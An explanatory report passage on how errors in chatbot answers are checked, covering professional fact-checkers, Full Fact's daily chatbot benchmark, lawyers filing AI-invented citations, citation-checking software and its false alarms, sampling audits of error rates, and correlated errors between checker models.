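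Rare errors may also lead people to stop checking altogether. This differs from the prevalence effect, which concerns people who are still looking. Some respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they checked AI results at first but did so less as they came to trust them. In the CSIRO experiment, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers. Neither finding proves that greater accuracy causes people to check less, but checking less would be a reasonable response. At the speed CSIRO participants worked with the full document, a checker would come across an error about every two and a half minutes if 30% of answers were wrong, and about every 38 minutes if 2% were.

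Weaker checking could cancel out some of the benefit of prevention, but how much depends on how good the checking was beforehand. The table shows two invented cases in which prevention halves the number of errors and people then become less vigilant.

| | Errors per 100 answers | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual reader, before | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Casual reader, after | 5 | 0% | 5 |
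| Careful checker, before | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Careful checker, after | 5 | 70% | 1.5 |

If better training halves the errors in AI answers, people who check less as a result can end up believing more false answers only if they used to catch more than half of the errors. Most ordinary users probably catch much less than that, so they would likely believe fewer false answers even if they stopped checking entirely. The risk is greater in places such as newsrooms and law firms, where people are supposed to catch nearly every error and could let more through if they became less careful.

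## Checking by professionals and the reuse of their findings

Professional fact-checkers look for sources that most readers wouldn't think to consult, and colleagues review their work before publication. But they mostly check public statements, such as a minister's speech or a widely shared video. They don't normally see a chatbot's answer, because it appears only to the person who asked. They can test a sample of these answers, and chatbots can draw on their published findings in later ones. Other professionals, such as lawyers, are supposed to check the AI text they use, but courts have found many lawyers who did not.

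### How a professional checks a claim

Fact-checkers come across far more claims than they can handle, so they favour ones that are spreading, could do harm and can be settled with evidence. A false post saying that Wexcombe residents can vote by text message would qualify just before an election. Fact-checkers also need to know whether someone has already checked a claim. *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) describes earlier newsroom research that concluded that software should show journalists what their colleagues have already checked.

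Next, the checker traces the copies of the post back to their origin, the satirical website's April 1 story. The checker then looks for evidence about the claim, starting with the county's voting page and the state's election law. A call to the county clerk would rule out an unannounced trial of text voting. For a medical or statistical claim, the checker might also consult a specialist.

Full Fact's *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories* describes a journalist's working day at the British charity. Once a week, the journalist starts at 7 a.m. to read the front pages and listen to politicians' interviews, so the team can contact the relevant offices about misleading claims sooner. The writer revises each draft with a reviewer until they agree on it, then does the same with a subeditor. One checker may be writing five pieces at a time, so a check can take much longer to appear than the time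 spent working on it.

Fact-checking continues after publication if a reader finds a mistake or the facts change. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), based at the Poynter Institute, an American journalism nonprofit, has a code of principles for its members. According to the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), members must disclose their methods, funding and correction policies, and document each check well enough for others to replicate it. Chatbot answers rarely come with that much documentation.

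Figures for how long checking takes are rare. Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020) describes misinformation as time-consuming and often difficult to check, and NYU Tandon's *True or false* notes that there has been little empirical research on how fact-checkers work. Wisconsin Watch, an American nonprofit newsroom, says that an editor or another checker typically spends eight to 12 hours verifying every word of one of its reports, and that a major package with photographs or video can take two full days.

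If each report takes eight to 12 hours to check, a full-time checker could check about 170 to 250 a year. If a report contains 100 claims, that averages only five to seven minutes per claim. But Wisconsin Watch is checking its own articles, so the reporters can hand over their notes and sources. Investigating a single rumour from scratch could easily take longer, because the checker may have to wait for officials to return calls.

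### Full Fact's chatbot benchmark

Full Fact has begun to test chatbots regularly. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results of a project in which its fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. The team prepared a benchmark answer to each of 22 questions, on subjects that ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They then marked the chatbots' responses by hand against five criteria:

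- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
- transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: whether the information is current
- consistency: whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings
- civic responsibility: whether answers on matters important to democracy are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation

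The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive ones. They did worse when a policy or figure had changed, and sometimes presented the old one as current. Several gave a single answer to questions on which England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. One chatbot failed to give a coherent answer. Chatbots in the American election test also struggled with rules that vary by place and change over time, so this weakness is not limited to one country or to voting.

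The design saves the checkers time. Working out the right answer usually takes longest, and Full Fact had to do it for only 22 questions. If each chatbot answered every question once a day, ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot. Comparing these with prepared answers takes much less work than researching each one, although someone has to update the prepared answers if the rules change.

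Asking every day also reveals errors that come and go. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong on 5% of days, at random. A single test has a 5% chance of finding the error, while 70 daily tests have a 97% chance. A developer who tries the question once and gets a good answer may therefore wrongly conclude that a complaint about it was mistaken.

Testing on more days does not make up for asking only a small number of questions, however. If a chatbot is always wrong on 5% of questions about British public life, a random sample of 22 will miss all of those questions about a third of the time. Full Fact also chose its questions to cover subjects that matter, so the results do not measure chatbots' general error rate. And since it has published the questions with its benchmark answers, developers could correct their chatbots' answers to those questions and leave similar errors in place. Later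 rounds will need new questions to detect this.

Like the election test, a benchmark can help someone who has already received a bad answer only if that person reads the report or the developer improves the chatbot before they ask again.

### Lawyers who did not check

Lawyers are in a better position because they can check a document before anyone relies on it, and they have a professional duty to do so. Many have still filed documents citing court cases that AI invented, although this is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, since a search of a legal database will normally show that the case does not exist.

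Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. Most involve fake citations. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the database had 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries in November 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by November 23. Charlotin includes some cases in which a court suspected AI use but never confirmed it.

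Having several lawyers on a case does not guarantee that one of them will check the citations. Hobbs and Hinson describe an American case in which eight of nine citations produced by a law firm's own AI tool were fictitious, and the court sanctioned three attorneys. A judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had broken professional rules over invented authorities in one brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two.

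A lawyer can also pick up AI text without setting out to use a chatbot. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes the newspaper as saying it understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

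Specialised products have not eliminated the problem either. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) finds the legal research tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis among those named in such cases, along with general chatbots and the writing assistant Grammarly. Besides including fabricated citations, the filings often misrepresent real precedents and attribute quotations to judges who never wrote them. These last two errors take longer to catch because someone has to read the decision.

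Many of the people in these cases are not lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally puts 64 of 100 British entries in a category made up mostly of people representing themselves. Lawyers or their firms account for 18, and the other 18 are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. People representing themselves may use AI more often, for example, or judges may question their citations more readily.

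The total number of cases also doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people filed. Charlotin's database recorded 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026. The rate would be 3.8% if people had filed 10,000 such documents in that period, and 0.04% if they had filed a million. The database also leaves out fake citations that no court noticed, and those that lawyers caught before filing leave no record. To measure how often checking fails, researchers would have to look up every citation in a random sample of filings.

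Charlotin concludes that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". After growing rapidly in 2025, the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, 117 had been recorded for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though some decisions may take time to reach the database. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If that is right, prevention has reduced the errors that lawyers were failing to catch. But Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that Charlotin also credits greater awareness of hallucinations, and the database can't show how much each contributed.

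Courts are also adding pressure to check AI output. In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, proposed requiring human review of filings prepared with generative AI, and it has since adopted a rule. Its *FRAP and Local Rules* shows that the court published its new rules on November 20 and that they take effect on January 1, 2027. Henderson reports that lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. If they break the rule, the court can strike the document, treat the affected argument as abandoned, dismiss the appeal or impose financial penalties.

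The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dropped a plan for its own AI rule in 2024 after lawyers argued that it was redundant because they already had to check their filings, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters. The Tenth Circuit's clerk told Reuters that the court keeps seeing AI-assisted filings that nobody has checked properly. A certificate at least reminds lawyers of the duty when they file. They can sign it without checking, just as someone can click a verification button without reading, but a lawyer who signs a false certificate could lose the appeal.

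### Giving a model finished fact checks

A lawyer's check normally protects only one document, but a published fact check can improve many later answers, because grounded chatbots can retrieve it whenever someone asks about the claim. Human checking then also helps prevent misinformation. In their model immunization experiment, Raza and colleagues also reused fact-checkers' work, but put it into the training data.

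DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, measured how much finished fact-checks help language models rate claims. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict PolitiFact's rating on its six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

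The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1. It starts with precision and recall for each rating. For "Pants on Fire", precision is the share of claims to which the model gave that rating that really had it. Recall is the share of real "Pants on Fire" claims that the model identified. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 40 claims are rated "Pants on Fire", and a model gives that rating to 20 claims, 10 of them correctly. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 25%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all six ratings, and a perfect model would score 1. Rare ratings count as much as common ones, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. If 30% of claims were "False" and a model called everything "False", it would be right 30% of the time but have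 a macro F1 of only 0.08.

Stanford's article about the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reports that models using only their own knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if all six ratings were equally common, so some models did no better than chance. They may still have been able to tell truth from falsehood, because the scoring counted a rating of "False" for a "Pants on Fire" claim as wrong.

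Reasoning raised the score by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, and they often cited PolitiFact itself. Google's models had trouble finding useful pages, even though the fact checks were on the web. The researchers then built a database of PolitiFact article summaries and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. Macro F1 more than tripled on average, a 233% increase, and the best setup went from 0.27 to 0.90.

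The experiment tested whether models could use fact checks that PolitiFact had already done. A summary of a fact check contains its main findings, so the models were closer to looking up an answer than to working one out. We can learn little from the result about claims that nobody has checked, for which the database would contain only checks of other claims. A model might then apply a check of a similar claim too broadly. For example, a finding that Wexcombe residents can't vote by text message doesn't establish whether they can request a mail ballot that way.

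DeVerna and colleagues argue that access to the right information limits these models more than their reasoning does. This is a fair reading of the results for claims that have already been fact-checked. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may search and reason much better. But a chatbot can't retrieve unpublished evidence, and much of a fact-checker's work is gathering evidence by telephone or from local records.

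A high score also measures agreement with PolitiFact, which is not quite the same as truth, since another organisation might reasonably rate a borderline claim differently. When the models searched the web, nearly 99% of the sources they cited were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but those sources leaned left politically, even with PolitiFact excluded. A developer who connected a chatbot to one organisation's fact checks would also inherit its choice of which claims to check. Using several organisations would reduce this problem, but the chatbot would then need a way to handle their disagreements.

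### Chatbot answers before and after a fact check

Starting in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing the fact check and again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

Full Fact's list contains 33 errors made before it published the relevant fact check and six made afterwards, and one entry can cover up to four models. Most of the earlier errors involved pictures or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. All three corrected the error after the fact check appeared. Grok also corrected an error about ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity, and one Gemini model corrected its false claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted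 Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both cited Full Fact's articles in their corrections.

Five of the six later entries were errors that persisted. Two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission, although Grok had used Full Fact's article to correct the same mistake. The sixth entry was a new error. After publication, Grok corrected a false quotation it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

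The comparison had no control group of similar claims for which Full Fact held back its articles. Other news organisations may have debunked the same pictures, and developers may have changed their models or search systems. Answers also vary by chance, as the daily benchmark showed. If a chatbot wrongly accepts each picture in half of all attempts, about half of its errors will disappear on a second attempt even if no one publishes anything. If an improved answer cites Full Fact's article, the article probably helped, but without a citation the cause of the improvement is unclear.

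Full Fact could test this properly by choosing some finished checks at random, delaying them for two days and asking the chatbots about all the claims several times a day. It would have to exclude urgent claims, since a delay could do harm. A chatbot developer could run a safer test by blocking Full Fact's website from the search results of randomly chosen test copies of its chatbot, because Full Fact could then publish every check on time.

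The companies objected that Full Fact, like the election researchers, had used an API instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files themselves. This matters because a model that can't open a link may be guessing about the picture. But its answer should then state that the link couldn't be opened, and confidently calling the picture real is still an error.

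Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, and by then Full Fact had published many of its checks. The retest is therefore good evidence that the consumer product can use a finished fact check, but not evidence of how it would have answered while a claim was new, when most people are likely to ask about it.

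### Who produces the checks

Chatbots therefore depend on new fact checks, and the supply has begun to shrink. According to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025), Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme, which had paid professionals to rate possible misinformation on Facebook and Instagram. The programme continues in other countries, but many organisations there worry that Meta will end it too.

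*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the lab's most recent count, found 437 active fact-checking projects on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Only ten projects started in 2025, while more than 30 stopped. The United States went from 65 projects to 61. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and the Ireland-based Logically Facts closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. The decline is still modest, at about 4% in a year, and there are more than twice as many projects as in 2016.

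The number of projects probably understates the loss, since an organisation that cuts half its staff still counts as one project. The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries in February 2026, and its results suggest a larger change than the project count does.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
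| Average share of revenue from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Organisations that checked claims about elections and politics | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Organisations that checked historical claims | 59.9% | 40.1% |

In 2025, 22.6% of the organisations called themselves financially sustainable, about two thirds described their finances as vulnerable, and 8.8% reported a crisis. More than half received at least 50% of their income from a single source, so one decision by a platform or a foundation can close an organisation that is otherwise doing well. Most of the organisations have ten or fewer full-time employees.

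When fact-checkers stop covering a subject, chatbots will find fewer corrections on it. Fact-checkers with less money have good reason to concentrate on claims that could do immediate harm, so they are now even less likely to look into the battle of Wexcombe.

AI companies benefit from this work but rarely pay for it. The IFCN found that 62.8% of organisations do not block AI crawlers, while only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% the year before. Leaving fact checks open to crawlers makes sense for organisations that want to correct falsehoods as widely as possible. But readers who get the finding from a chatbot have less reason to visit the fact-checker's site, where some might have donated. The survey shows no general loss of readers so far, since 62% of organisations said their audience had grown in 2025. Their larger problem for now is that this growth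 has not brought in enough money to replace what the platforms used to pay.

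## Software that helps people check

Professional fact-checkers can check only a tiny share of what chatbots write. Software can check every claim in an answer and point a person to the doubtful ones. It saves the most work when it rarely flags true claims, which is harder than catching false ones.

### From an answer to a list of doubtful claims

*Stick to What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to be more accurate, describes a typical system. Software splits an AI model's answer into sentences, and a language model turns each sentence into separate claims. A search finds the five most relevant passages for each claim, and a model then labels the claim as supported or not supported by those passages. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which introduces a competition for such software, adds a step that first looks for an existing fact check. If a person will review the results,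 the software flags the unsupported claims.

An answer about Wexcombe might come out like this:

| Claim | What the search finds | Software's label | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early voting starts on October 19. | The county's voting page | Supported | Yes |
| Polls close at 7 p.m. on election day. | The county's voting page, which gives 8 p.m. | Not supported | No |
| The courthouse has a wheelchair ramp. | Nothing about a ramp | Not supported | Yes |
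| The courthouse stands on a battlefield. | Copies of the tourist brochure | Supported | No |

The reviewer now has two claims to check instead of four. One is a real error and the other is a false alarm, but the software fails to flag the battlefield legend.

Splitting an answer into claims can also hide errors. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that reports a score of 58.1 for a new method and 52.3 for an older one. Both numbers are right, but they come from different versions of the test, so the 5.8-point improvement means nothing. Software that checked only the two numbers would pass both. Checking the many claims in a long answer also forces a trade-off between precision and efficiency, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

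Google DeepMind built an early system of this kind, SAFE, in 2024. It used a language model to split answers into claims and Google Search to find evidence. VentureBeat reported that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims and cost about a twentieth as much as they did. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. They called SAFE superhuman, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

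The figures support Marcus. If SAFE was right in 76% of the disagreements, and those made up 28% of the claims, the raters were wrong on at least 21% of all claims, which is a low standard to beat. The comparison also can't reveal claims that SAFE and the raters both got wrong.

### False alarms and rare errors

Citations are a good test of checking software because it is usually clear whether a cited work exists. An audit by the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested software that looks for such citations. They collected 2,526 citations, some real and some false in one of 14 ways, such as a real paper's title with one word changed. These are some of the results from the main test set:

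| Software | False citations caught | True citations flagged | Estimated cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's identifier only | 22% | 4% | $0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | At least $3.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | $5.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | $0.25 |

All of these models have successors, which may do better. Even the most expensive setup in the table costs only about half a cent per citation, so the time people spend on false alarms matters more than the price of running the models.

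As with filters for training data, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when errors are rare. Suppose someone runs a tool on 1,000 citations, and it catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. If fewer than 100 of the citations are false, the tool will produce more false alarms than correct flags.

| | If 1% are false | If 20% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False citations in the batch | 10 | 200 |
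| False citations flagged | 9 | 180 |
| True citations flagged | 99 | 80 |
| All flags | 108 | 260 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 69% |

Most flags are correct in a suspicious batch, such as papers by an author who has already invented sources, but in an ordinary batch 11 out of 12 flags are on correct citations of real papers. A conference that rejected papers based on flags alone would mostly punish innocent authors, so Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend human review of every flag. They estimate that about 2% of citations in submitted papers are false. At that rate, roughly one in six of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags and one in nine of Claude Opus 4.7's would be correct.

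The tool can still save a lot of work if somebody follows up on its flags. In the ordinary batch, a reviewer would look up 108 citations to find nine false ones. That is 12 lookups for each false citation found, compared with 100 without the tool. The tool doesn't help if nobody has time for 108 lookups, or if frequent false alarms lead reviewers to ignore the flags. With DeepSeek-V3.2's error rates, the reviewer would have to look up about 700 of the 1,000 citations, which is hardly better than checking them all.

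Better prevention makes this problem worse. If only 0.5% of the citations were false, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 8% to 4%. Improvements in AI writing could therefore make a checking tool less worthwhile, even if the tool worked as well as before.

Giving the models access to databases helped them catch more false citations but also increased false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13% of true citations without searching and 43% when it searched. The models tended to flag a citation as soon as one database lacked the paper, although no database is complete. In a simpler test with three databases, flagging a citation when at least one lacked the paper caught 84% of the false citations but also flagged 73% of the true ones. Flagging it only when all three lacked the paper reduced false alarms to 5% of true citations but caught only 25% of the false ones.

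Recent papers are also harder for a model to check, because it may not have seen them in training. GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% of older ones.

The best results came from a two-stage system. A program that follows fixed rules compared each citation with the databases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. The system caught 99% of the false citations and flagged about 4% of the true ones. But Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these results as an upper limit.

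Anyone who uses such a tool also needs to retest it periodically. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false alarm rate rose from 7% to 15% and its detection rate from 75% to 91%, even though the model's name, the instructions and the settings had not changed.

### Checking a claim against a document

A citation may be real and still not support the claim beside it. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a checking tool called GauntletScore, tested it on a public collection of 29,320 claims, each paired with a source text and a human judgment of whether the text supports it. Two inexpensive models checked every claim, and a third, more expensive one also checked it unless both confidently rated the claim as supported. The tool counted a contradiction only if two models found it.

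GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 79.5%, level with the best published system. A tool that accepted everything would score 50%. At these rates, if 50 of a document's 1,000 claims lacked support, GauntletScore would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 172 supported ones.

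Such a tool may be more useful for clearing claims than for flagging them. When both inexpensive models were confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. A hurried reviewer could skip those claims at fairly low risk, but these were only a fifth of all claims. For the rest, the reviewer would probably do better with the relevant passages than with an AI explanation, because such explanations made people miss more errors in the CSIRO experiment.

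The test doesn't require software to do some of the hardest parts of fact-checking: finding the right document, deciding between sources that disagree and judging claims about cause and effect. GauntletScore attempts all three in normal use, but Hobbs and Hinson switched those functions off for the test. A tool with a high score might therefore still miss the claim about voting by text message, because the satirical source of that claim supports it.

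Outsiders can verify the score because the company has published the tool's verdict on every claim, but they can't rerun the test without the software and the names of the three models, which the company keeps secret.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

A company or regulator may want to know how often a chatbot is wrong without finding every error. People can check a random sample of its claims and estimate the error rate from that. The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically misses, is:

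standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the true error rate and *n* is the number of claims checked. If 5% of claims are false, checking 475 gives a standard error of one percentage point, so the estimate will be within about two points of the truth 95% of the time. This holds whether the chatbot has made 100,000 claims or 100 million. Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks.

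Reviewing the claims a checking tool flags uncovers only its false alarms. To estimate how many errors the tool misses, people have to check a random sample of the claims it didn't flag. This audit corrects only the errors in the sample.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, studied two ways to reduce the number of human checks needed. The first uses the model's stated confidence. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by confidence and simulated audits that sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 answers checked, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. Checking equal numbers from each group was worse, at 4.6 points, because too many checks went to small groups. The method works even if the model is overconfident,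 as long as some groups are more accurate than others.

The second method has an AI verifier judge a large number of answers. People check only enough of them to learn how often the verifier is wrong, then correct for its mistakes:

accuracy = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Here *q* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, *s* is the share of right answers it accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If *s* is 95%, *f* is 30% and *q* is 82%, the accuracy is (0.82 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 80%.

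This verifier judges 90% of the answers correctly, yet it saves no human work. People have to estimate *s* and *f* from a sample, and any error in those estimates carries over into the result. Reaching a standard error of two points would take 400 human checks without the verifier and about 420 with it. If the verifier accepted only 10% of wrong answers instead of 30%, about 190 would be enough. Both figures for the verifier are best cases, because they assume that its judgments are free and unlimited and that people can easily find enough wrong answers to test it on.

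Choi and colleagues had eight models verify one another's answers, for 56 pairs in all. Using a verifier reduced the number of human checks in six pairs on text questions and in none on questions with images. The largest reduction, about 31%, came when GPT-5.5 verified the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as a direct audit.

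With the price of the AI judgments included, the verifier saved money in the best of the six pairs if a human check cost more than about nine cents. In the worst pair, a human check had to cost more than $21.55. These results come from multiple-choice questions, and open-ended answers could be harder to verify. A verifier that doesn't help estimate the error rate may still be good at finding individual errors.

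### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A language model that checks a chatbot's answer was probably trained on much of the same text as the chatbot. If that text included the many copies of the Wexcombe brochure, the checker may confirm the chatbot's claim that the battle took place.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would also tempt people. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it marked their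 shared mistakes as correct.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 1% of false claims will get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, 3.7% will get past both. If the models make exactly the same mistakes, 10% will, because the second model catches nothing that the first misses.

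Using a checker from a different company helped little in tests of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore matter more than choosing one from a different company.

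Some errors that models share can be found without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. These contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. The method would miss the Wexcombe legend if both models accepted that the battle happened and rejected the statement that it didn't.

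Adding models brings diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, far more than chance would explain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, which are cheaper and return probabilities instead of text, made many of the same errors as language models. Two of GauntletScore's three models are decision models, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears.

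A checker that uses different evidence is probably more valuable than another model. To check a claim about the battle of Wexcombe, for example, it could search military records instead of the web.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers on social media

On the social network X, users can ask for a fact check by tagging a chatbot such as Grok or Perplexity in a reply. No person reviews the chatbot's verdict before readers see it.

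*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans on how such verdicts affect trust. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with a chatbot and rated it again. One chatbot searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning view, while another had right-leaning sites and instructions. Participants used both in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

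| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A chatbot's correct verdicts reduced trust in false headlines about equally whether or not it seemed to share the participant's politics. In the first experiment, however, trust in true headlines rose less when both the headline and the chatbot were far from the participant's views. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from participants feeling expected to follow the verdict.

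Wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered trust about as much as correct verdicts raised it. By the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that called half of all true headlines false would leave average trust in them roughly unchanged. The chatbots in the study labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, but the researchers had taken the false headlines from fact-checkers' websites and told the chatbots to cite fact-checking sources where possible. As in the PolitiFact experiment, existing fact checks probably made the task much easier than judging a new rumour.

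*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an older experiment that tested ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines with 2,159 Americans. The verdicts could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT had labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true. Current models are far more capable, but people may still believe their wrong verdicts.

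A chatbot can also do harm by declining to give a verdict. When the chatbots in the newer study called a true headline unverifiable, average trust in the headline fell by 0.63 points in the first experiment but rose by 0.19 in the second.

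## What prevention and checking cost as use grows

Every check takes somebody's time or a paid call to a model, so the cost of checking grows with the number of answers people read, though a single published fact check can correct many answers. Much of prevention costs the same however many people read the answers, but some of it adds a cost for every answer. The usual economic argument for prevention, that its cost stays fixed while the cost of checking grows, is therefore only partly right.

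### A formula for the total cost

One formula can cover the cost of both approaches and of the errors that get past them:

total cost = *F* + *N*[*g* + *s*·*c* + *e*(1 − *s*·*d*)*L*]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *F* | Fixed cost of prevention for each model, such as filtering data or post-training |
| *N* | Number of claims people read |
| *g* | Added cost of grounding, per claim |
| *s* | Share of claims that somebody checks |
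| *c* | Cost of one check |
| *e* | Error rate |
| *d* | Detection rate |
| *L* | Loss from an error that nobody catches |

The last term covers the uncaught errors. If people read 1,000 claims and 5% are false, there are 50 errors. If they check 20% of the claims, they will look at about ten of those errors and, with a detection rate of 74%, catch about seven. The other 43 each cost *L*.

Checking one more claim costs *c*. The claim is false with probability *e*, and the checker then catches the error with probability *d* and saves *L*. A check therefore pays when:

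*e*·*d*·*L* > *c*, or *L* > *c* ÷ (*e*·*d*)

This condition does not depend on the number of claims, *N*. More users raise the total cost of checking but don't change whether a particular check is worth doing.

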